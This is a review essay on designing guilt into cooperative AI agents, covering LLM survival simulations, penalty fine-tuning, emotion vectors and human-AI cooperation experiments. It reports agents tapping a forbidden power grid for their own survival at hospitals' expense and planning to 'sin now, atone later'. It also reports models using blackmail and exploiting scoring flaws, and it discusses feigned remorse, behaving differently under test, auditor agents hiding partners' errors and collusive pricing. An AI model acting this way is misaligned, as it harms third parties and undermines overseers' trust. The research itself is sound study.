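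Mohammadi and Yavari (2025) tested guilt in *Survival at Any Cost?*. Four copies of a model had to survive 13 turns, and each turn used up one unit of power. They could share a battery or tap a forbidden grid, which gave 10 units but took power from hospitals and homes. Tapping the grid raised an agent's guilt level. When the level passed a threshold, the program added a message to the agent's next prompt that included the sentence "I feel a strong sense of guilt." A second variable represented satisfaction after helpful acts.

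This is the counter and threshold of Pereira and colleagues, with a sentence in place of the guilt cost γ. Mohammadi and Yavari tried it on two of the worst offenders among the 11 models they had tested. They also tried putting the same moral and emotional directions in the prompt from the start, and keeping a written memory of each violation. The table gives the approximate share of turns on which agents tapped the grid:

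| Model and power supply | No guilt | Directions in advance | Messages after the act | Messages and memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, scarce | 69% | 16% | 16% | 11% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, plentiful | 47% | 5% | 9% | 7% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B, scarce | 60% | 40% | 13% | 8% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B, plentiful | 37% | 3% | 7% | 2% |

Mohammadi and Yavari conclude that ordinary prompting is far less effective than their system, but this was true only for Qwen when power was scarce. Directions given in advance worked just as well as the system for Gemini when power was scarce, and better than the messages alone for both models when power was plentiful. However, agents given advance directions often planned to "sin now, atone later". Sending a message only after the act prevented this.

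Under scarcity, the four Qwen agents with messages and memory tapped the grid an average of 3.9 times per run between them, with very little variation. This is consistent with each agent tapping once and then stopping, as an adaptive agent would. But one tap gave an agent four times the 2.5 units it needed to draw from the battery, so it also had little reason to tap again, although agents without guilt kept tapping anyway.

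The guilty agents changed their conduct, and some also apologised and gave power to others. Giving up power was a real loss, because agents without power die in this game, but the guilt itself deducted nothing. Mohammadi and Yavari describe these repairs as spontaneous, but the guilt message also included a statement that the agent had an impulse to rectify its mistake. A fairer test would inform the agent of its guilt without suggesting what to do about it.

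### Training with a penalty

A designer can also train restraint into a model. In *Moral Alignment for LLM Agents*, Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2025) took the norm penalty they had used on simpler learners and applied it to Gemma2-2b-it, an open model with about two billion parameters. The model played a repeated prisoner's dilemma equivalent to a donation game with b = 3 and c = 1, with one point added to each player's payoff every round. Defecting against a partner that had cooperated in the previous round brought a penalty of 3, three times the gain from defecting.

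The prompt called the moves "action1" and "action2" and asked for the highest possible score. Training lasted 1,000 episodes, with either tit-for-tat or another learning model as the partner. Against tit-for-tat, the reward determined what the model learned:

| Reward | What the model learned |
|---|---|
| Points from the game | To defect |
| The penalty alone | Almost never to defect against a cooperator, and to cooperate in general |
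| Points and the penalty | To cooperate about half the time, while avoiding defection against cooperators |
| Both players' points added together | To cooperate |

Tennant and colleagues tested whether a model could unlearn selfishness by training it on the game's points for 500 episodes and then on a moral reward for another 500. It became more cooperative during the second half, but not as cooperative as models trained on the moral reward throughout. In later tests, it played similarly to those models.

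The researchers then tested the models on four other two-player games, including the stag hunt, with new names for the moves. Models trained with the penalty alone played close to tit-for-tat: they almost never defected against a partner that had just cooperated, and mostly defected against one that had just defected. Models trained on the players' combined points cooperated in every game, even where defecting would have earned the pair more.

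It is less certain how far the norm itself carried over to the test games. When the researchers kept the original labels but swapped their meanings, the model's behaviour changed, so part of what it had learned was tied to the words "action1" and "action2". *MoralReason* (2025) objects that the test games were too similar to the training game to prove that the norm generalised.

The result may also depend on the model. According to an unreviewed model card on FriendliAI, a similar penalty combined with the game's points turned Gemma-2-2B into an exact tit-for-tat player but made Mistral-7B cooperate almost regardless of what its partner did.

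The trained model gives up the point it could gain by exploiting a cooperator. But the penalty exists only during training, so the finished model loses nothing if it does cheat someone, and its training gave it no reason to make amends. This is closer to a conscience that prevents wrongdoing than to guilt, which comes afterwards. Training that kind of restraint may not require a penalty. *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences* (2025) describes fine-tuning GPT-4o directly on choices derived from a moral utility function.

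### Guilt inside the model

Researchers can also look for guilt in a model's internal activity. Sofroniew and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write stories about characters experiencing each of 171 emotions. For each emotion, they averaged the model's internal activity over that emotion's stories and subtracted the average for all emotions. The result is an "emotion vector", a direction in the model's activity that corresponds to the emotion. The vector for "guilty" favours words such as "guilt", "conscience" and "shame".

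Adding an emotion vector to the model's activations can change its choices. Sofroniew and colleagues asked the model to choose between pairs of activities and converted its choices into Elo scores, the rating system used in chess. Adding the "blissful" vector while the model processed an activity's description raised that activity's score by 212 points on average, and adding the "hostile" vector lowered it by 303. On the usual Elo scale, these changes would move an activity from winning half its comparisons with another activity to winning about 77% and 15% of them, respectively. Emotion vectors also affected how often the model used blackmail or exploited flaws in how a task was scored.

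Hong (2026) repeated the first part of this work on the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B. Nine of 11 checks succeeded, but adding the vectors affected behaviour differently, so the causal results may not carry over between models.

Sofroniew and colleagues stress that none of this implies that the model feels anything. For guilt, the useful experiment would be to strengthen the "guilty" vector after an agent had cheated its partner, and measure whether the agent repaid the partner and stopped cheating, since apologising more would not be enough to pass the test.

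They also found no evidence of a lasting emotional state in the model's activity. The vectors mostly track the emotion relevant to the current passage, although the model can use earlier text. In the evolutionary models, by contrast, an agent's guilt level carries over from round to round. A language-model agent would have to reconstruct its guilt from the transcript, and would lose it if someone deleted the transcript. This may be why a written memory of violations helped in Mohammadi and Yavari's simulation.

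### When nobody is watching

No agent in these experiments had a secret wrong to repair. Ufeoshi and colleagues told both copies exactly what had happened. In Mohammadi and Yavari's simulation, agents received a running count of violations as part of the information about their surroundings.

The last round of a game of known length comes closer to a test of guilt, because the partner sees a defection but can't retaliate. Against generous partners in the experiment by de Melo and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 4.6 always cooperated in the last round (round 20) and GPT-5.2 always defected. Gemini 3 always cooperated if its partner had a good reputation; otherwise, its choice depended partly on the partner's face. GPT-5.2's cooperation in earlier rounds therefore looks strategic, while Claude's could reflect either a conscience or a habit of cooperating. *Large language models converge on competitive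 rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) also reports differences between providers and between generations of models, so a result for one Claude or GPT model may not hold for the next.

Tennant and colleagues' tests also offer some indirect evidence. The penalised model almost never defected against a cooperator, even though its partner moved at random and so did not retaliate. But the prompt did not indicate that defecting was safe.

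A proper test of guilt-like behaviour would let an agent cheat in a game where partners sometimes lose points by accident. The agent would know that its partner couldn't tell cheating from bad luck. It could then return some points anonymously, which would lower its own final score, and play further rounds under the same conditions. If it repaid only when the partner could see what it had done, the repayment would be a way of influencing how the partner treated it. If it also repaid in secret and cheated less afterwards, it would pass the test. Even then, researchers would need to check that it hadn't acted this way because it thought the experimenters were watching.

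## The argument for designing guilt into cooperative agents

The researchers who modelled guilt also recommend it to designers. Pereira and colleagues write that agents with a capacity for guilt make the whole system more cooperative, even if guilt seems to put each agent at a disadvantage. Cimpeanu and colleagues suggest including guilt in future artificial moral agents so that they behave as people expect, and using the models to decide where in a network to place them. *Understanding Emergent Behaviours in Multi-Agent Systems with Evolutionary Game Theory* (2022) makes the same suggestion. The argument has four steps:

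1. Guilt-prone agents can survive in competition with agents that feel no guilt.
2. Populations that contain them cooperate more.
3. Artificial agents will face similar dilemmas and similar competition.
4. Designers should therefore build guilt into them.

The papers present results to support the claims about survival and cooperation, but mostly assume the similarity. The results are also conditional. Social guilt spread when the payoff lost to guilt fell within the right range and reading partners reduced payoffs only slightly, and it was never tested against tit-for-tat. O'Connor draws only conditional conclusions from her own models, of the form "if X obtains, guilt can provide individual fitness benefits".

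A designer who controls every agent can program them all to cooperate, so guilt doesn't need to survive competition with other strategies. In the standard ten-round game, two agents programmed to cooperate earn 10 each, while two adaptive guilt-prone agents earn 7.9 each. Guilt's survival matters in open systems, where other people can add or change agents.

Designers also wouldn't want to copy the adaptive agent exactly, since it cheats every new partner once. Pereira and colleagues say that people trust cooperators more if they never considered defecting. A more sensible design would start by cooperating and reserve guilt for mistakes, like the guilt-prone agent in Rosenstock and O'Connor's model.

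### Reactions to the 2025 paper

In Science News' *Can AI ‘feel’ guilt?*, Cimpeanu suggests people may find it easier to trust an agent if they feel it thinks the way they do. He also expects that emotions, at least in the functional sense, could emerge on their own in groups of AIs that can mutate or reprogram themselves. The simulations don't test this second idea because, as the article points out, they show whether guilt can spread once some agents have it, but not how it first appears.

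The article also quotes Sarita Rosenstock, who was not involved in the study. She warns against drawing strong conclusions from a single set of simulations, because any such set rests on many assumptions. She values the paper as "an exploration of the possibility space" that shows where guilt can and can't last. She also worries about applying the result, because it is unclear what besides money would count as a verifiable cost for an AI, and a chatbot can apologize without losing anything. If nobody can see its inner workings, a misaligned AI could feign remorse and offend again.

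### Do deployed agents compete for survival?

Selection requires agents that differ, a way to copy them, and a score that determines which ones spread. Commercial software goes through something like this when developers replace old versions and customers abandon products that disappoint them. But here the score depends on what owners and customers care about, which may have little to do with an agent's payoff in a game.

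Suppose that owners look only at the money their agents bring in, and that guilt is a number inside the program. Two adaptive agents then bring their owners 9 each over ten rounds, not counting the 1.1 that each agent subtracts for guilt. A non-adaptive agent, which shows guilt but keeps cheating, brings its owner 18 from an adaptive partner. In the original model, the same agent would finish with 7, because guilt would take away 11. The guilt penalty therefore doesn't stop these owners from choosing the agent that cheats.

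Owners may also want things that the game leaves out. A company might choose an agent that earns 8 and keeps its suppliers over one that earns 9 and drives them away. Regulators or insurers could also reward good conduct. Selection might then favour guilt for reasons that aren't in the models.

Software also changes in larger steps than the models allow. In the well-mixed population of 100 with a social cost of 0.5, a lone guilt-prone agent had almost no chance of replacing the defectors, because guilt-prone agents did better than defectors only once there were 43 of them. A company that runs 43 of the agents could make them all guilt-prone with one update. This strengthens the case for designing guilt into agents, since designers can start from a position that evolution would almost never reach. But another update could undo this just as quickly by turning 58 of the agents into defectors.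 A guilt-prone population that resists a single mutant therefore still has little protection if one owner can change thousands of copies overnight.

### What a program can lose

For guilt to work between agents with different owners, the penalty must take away something the owner values, and partners must be able to confirm the loss. Subtracting reward during training does not meet these conditions, because the finished model loses nothing when it cheats. Having an agent give up computing time or sit out a turn may also fail, because its owner could run a second copy to do the work.

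Money is the clearest candidate for the penalty, as long as the agent's owner loses it and doesn't just move it to another account they control. One solution is a deposit held by a third party, who deducts from it whenever the agent admits a wrong. The third party could destroy the money, but paying it to the victim would deter cheating equally well and waste less.

The penalty would also have to vary with how much the agent could gain by cheating. A fixed penalty of $20 deters an agent from cheating a supplier out of $10 but is trivial if the agent can gain $10,000. Someone therefore has to estimate the gain from each wrong, which is easy in the donation game because the gain is always c.

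With any of these penalties, the owner bears the loss for a decision the program made. This gives owners a reason to choose well-behaved programs and may help keep the blame with people, but it is closer to a company's liability for its products than to self-punishment. It resembles guilt only in that the agent reports its own offence, possibly before anyone else has noticed.

### Removing the guilt

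An owner who installs guilt in an agent can usually remove it later. The table shows what an owner would earn from ten rounds against a social adaptive partner, with b = 2, c = 1 and γ = 1.1, if the partner believes every display of remorse.

| What the owner does | Owner earns |
|---|---|
| Leaves the agent's guilt in place | 7.9 |
| Removes the penalty, but the agent still shows remorse and reforms | 9 |
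| Removes the penalty and the reform, but the agent still shows remorse | 18 |
| Removes guilt completely, including the display | 0 |

With social guilt, openly removing an agent's guilt backfires because the partner never starts cooperating. This is an advantage over private guilt, where an agent without guilt would earn 18. But secretly removing the penalty always benefits the owner, who gains 1.1 even if the agent still reforms. A display of guilt is then no evidence of how agents with less scrupulous owners will behave.

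If partners can recognise an altered agent before the match and refuse to cooperate with it, its owner earns 18 when the agent goes undetected and 0 when it is caught. The owner does better to leave guilt in place only if partners catch at least 56% of altered agents. If they catch only 20%, deterring the owner also requires a fine of more than 32.5 each time an altered agent is caught, about four times what an honest agent earns in the match. The fine would then provide much of the incentive to cooperate that guilt was supposed to provide.

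### Checking code and records

Partners may be able to verify artificial guilt better than people can read faces, because an auditor can examine a program, test it on thousands of cases and share the result. If an audit uses 1,000 units of payoff and covers a version of the program that plays 100,000 matches, that comes to 0.01 units per match. By comparison, an agent in Cimpeanu and colleagues' model that bears a social cost of 0.1 per round loses 1 unit in a ten-round match with an unemotional defector.

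The audit is useful only if the owner runs the version that the auditor examined. Owners could change the agent later, or add instructions that override the guilt in particular situations. Even an unchanged agent may be hard to audit. A short program may contain a readable rule that deducts γ after a defection, but a neural network has no such line, so testers can only sample its behaviour, and it might behave differently when it detects a test.

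Records of past conduct and payments avoid some of these problems. A partner doesn't need to understand an agent's program to see that the agent has compensated 40 victims and rarely cheated again. But the owner of an agent with a bad record could register it under a new name. Requiring a large deposit for each new name would help, though it would also keep out honest newcomers with little money.

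Good verification also weakens the case for guilt. If a partner can confirm that a program will punish itself after cheating, it can probably confirm that the program won't cheat deliberately. Guilt would then be useful mainly for mistakes and unforeseen situations.

### Would something simpler do?

Plain conditional cooperation is the obvious alternative to guilt. Tit-for-tat did better than social guilt when added to the well-mixed model, and generous versions can recover from mistakes without any penalty. There is also evidence that machines can cooperate with people this way. *Cooperating with Machines* (2017) tested an algorithm called S# with human partners in five repeated games, and attributes its success to mechanisms that were "non-trivial, but ultimately simple".

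Outside penalties are another option. A marketplace that fined cheating agents more than c would remove the temptation whether or not the agents had guilt. It could also fine first offences, which the adaptive agent routinely commits. However, someone would have to detect the offence, identify the owner and collect the money. This is difficult when the agents belong to companies in different countries, and the models were intended for systems that organise themselves without a central authority.

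The best case for guilt concerns wrongs that only the wrongdoer knows about. A purchasing agent might tell a supplier that an order is certain, and later find that it misread its instructions. The supplier has turned down other work and blames bad luck when the order falls through. Tit-for-tat wouldn't help, because the supplier doesn't know it was wronged, and a marketplace wouldn't know whom to fine. But the agent knows about its error, and guilt could lead it to tell the supplier, pay for the loss and check its instructions more carefully next time.

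Drawing on the psychologist Michael Tomasello, Cimpeanu and colleagues describe guilt as a judgement about an earlier judgement, in which an act that seemed right at the time now seems wrong. They also call it "self-debugging", in which an agent works out what it should have done instead. Their model leaves out this side of guilt. Pereira and colleagues had earlier proposed that showing guilt could also reassure a partner that the harm was unintended, since others can't read intentions perfectly.

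This is a good argument for building agents that detect, disclose and repair their own mistakes, but a weaker one for making them punish themselves. The supplier gains from the disclosure and the payment. An extra loss that benefits nobody would matter only as evidence of sincerity, and the agent has already given better evidence by confessing to something it could have hidden.

Such an agent could still be hard to sell. Every confession might expose its owner to a claim for compensation, so an owner who cared only about money would switch the guilt off. Guilt about hidden wrongs therefore seems most likely to last where the law requires disclosure, or where customers can tell which companies leave it on and prefer those companies.

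### How people treat artificial partners

In many applications, agents would have to cooperate with people, who may not treat them as they would another person. *Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines* (2026) describes a recurrent "machine penalty", in which people often cooperate less with a partner when they know it is artificial.

In *Exploiting the machine* (Barreda-Tarrazona, Jaramillo-Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2025), participants at the Universitat Jaume I in Spain played one-shot and repeated prisoner's dilemmas, either with other people or with an artificial agent that acted on behalf of a person. In the one-shot games, the type of partner made no difference. In the repeated games, people were less likely to cooperate with the artificial agent.

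The researchers also asked participants what they expected their partners to do. This helps separate distrust from exploitation, since someone who expects to be cheated may defect in self-defence. People who expected cooperation were more likely to defect against an artificial partner than against a human one, even though a real person stood to lose. *Algorithm exploitation* (Deroy, 2021) reports a similar pattern from nine experiments, in which people expected AI partners to cooperate but were less willing to cooperate in return.

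These results suggest that people would exploit an agent with private guilt, because it would cooperate with everyone after its first offence. Social guilt offers more protection, but it requires the agent to detect remorse in people. The agent would mistake someone who defected by accident for an unemotional defector if that person didn't express regret in a form it recognised.

Other experiments suggest the penalty isn't fixed. *Overcoming the Machine Penalty with Imperfectly Fair AI Agents* (2024) gave AI agents selfish, cooperative or fair personas and tested them with 1,152 participants. Only the fair agents drew as much cooperation as human partners, although they sometimes broke promises made before the game. Anwar and Georgalos (2026), in *Playing Against the Machine*, found high cooperation when 126 people could chat with a GPT-5.2 partner during repeated games. In *Bounded Normative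 Equivalence in Human-AI Cooperation* (2026), where people received only anonymous feedback about the group as a whole, the group's behaviour predicted cooperation but the label "human" or "AI" did not.

None of these experiments gave the agent guilt, so they can't confirm Cimpeanu's suggestion that people would trust an agent with guilt more. A useful test would repeat the Jaume I games with an artificial partner that compensated people after cheating them, and compare it with one that made the same moves but paid no compensation.

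### Making agents cooperate, or making them respond

In *Promoting Cooperation in the Public Goods Game using Artificial Intelligent Agents*, Hintze and Adami (2024) asked which kinds of AI agent would make the simulated people around them more cooperative. Each player belonged to a group of five and could contribute 1 to a common pool, which was multiplied by r and shared equally. A contributor got back r/5 of its own contribution, so contributing was a loss whenever r was below 5. Hintze and Adami replaced some of a player's four neighbours with AI agents and tried three policies for those agents.

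Agents that always contributed did not make the players more willing to contribute. With r = 3, two such agents add 1.2 to a player's share whether or not the player contributes, and a player who contributes still gives up 1 to get back 0.6.

Under the second policy, the players controlled how often the agents around them contributed. They set the agents to contribute and kept their own money. Michigan State University's *Can AI make society less selfish?* says this made the situation worse, but the preprint reports that the players' threshold for contributing didn't change. The result also depends on the agents paying for their own contributions. An owner who paid for them would lose 0.4 on every contribution at r = 3, and would do better to set the agents to defect. A company whose purchasing agent spends the company's money is closer to that owner's position.

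Only the third policy worked. The agents copied the player, so a player who contributed could count on its two agents to do the same. At r = 3, the three contributions returned 1.8 to the player for the 1 it gave up. If ρ is the share of neighbours that are copying agents, and k is the number of neighbours, contributing is worthwhile when

$$r \ge \frac{k+1}{\rho k + 1}$$

With four neighbours, the threshold falls from 5 when none of them copy to 2.5 when one does and about 1.7 when two do.

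Hintze and Adami's agents have no guilt, but their comparison of agents that always contribute with agents that copy others is relevant to it. After its first offence, an agent with private guilt behaves like one that always contributes, and so gives others little reason to change. An agent with social guilt responds to what its partner does, as the copying agents do, but this could be programmed without guilt. Copying would also be harder for real agents. The Brighter Side of News' *How artificial intelligence can reduce selfish behavior and reshape society* notes that the model lets agents observe and copy players perfectly and includes no networks.

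### Whom the cooperation serves

The donation game counts only the payoffs of the two agents playing it, so more cooperation always looks like an improvement, but it may not be one when other people are affected. Suppose two shops use pricing agents, and keeping prices high earns each shop an extra 1 a day but costs their customers 3. In the game between the agents, keeping prices high is cooperation and undercutting is defection. A guilt-prone agent that cut its price would penalise itself for wronging its rival, then raise the price again.

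Agents could also favour their own kind. Hintze and Adami imagine a carmaker that programs its self-driving cars to be more accommodating to other cars of the same brand. The cars would cooperate well with each other, and this might even help sales, but other drivers would wait longer. Copying human guilt too closely could make this problem worse, because people feel guiltier about harming members of their own group than about harming outsiders, as Cimpeanu and colleagues point out.

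The conflict is sharpest when one agent audits another's work, because the auditor may have to report an error that gets its partner shut down. If the auditor's guilt depends on the harm it does to its partner, it has a reason not to report the error, and its silence would harm the people who rely on the audit.

A designer could avoid some of these problems by defining wrongs in terms of everyone affected, including the owner and people outside the interaction. But their interests conflict, so the designer would first have to decide what the agent owes each of them. For example, a purchasing agent should incur guilt for lying to a seller about a rival offer but not for negotiating a low price, even though both save its owner money at the seller's expense.
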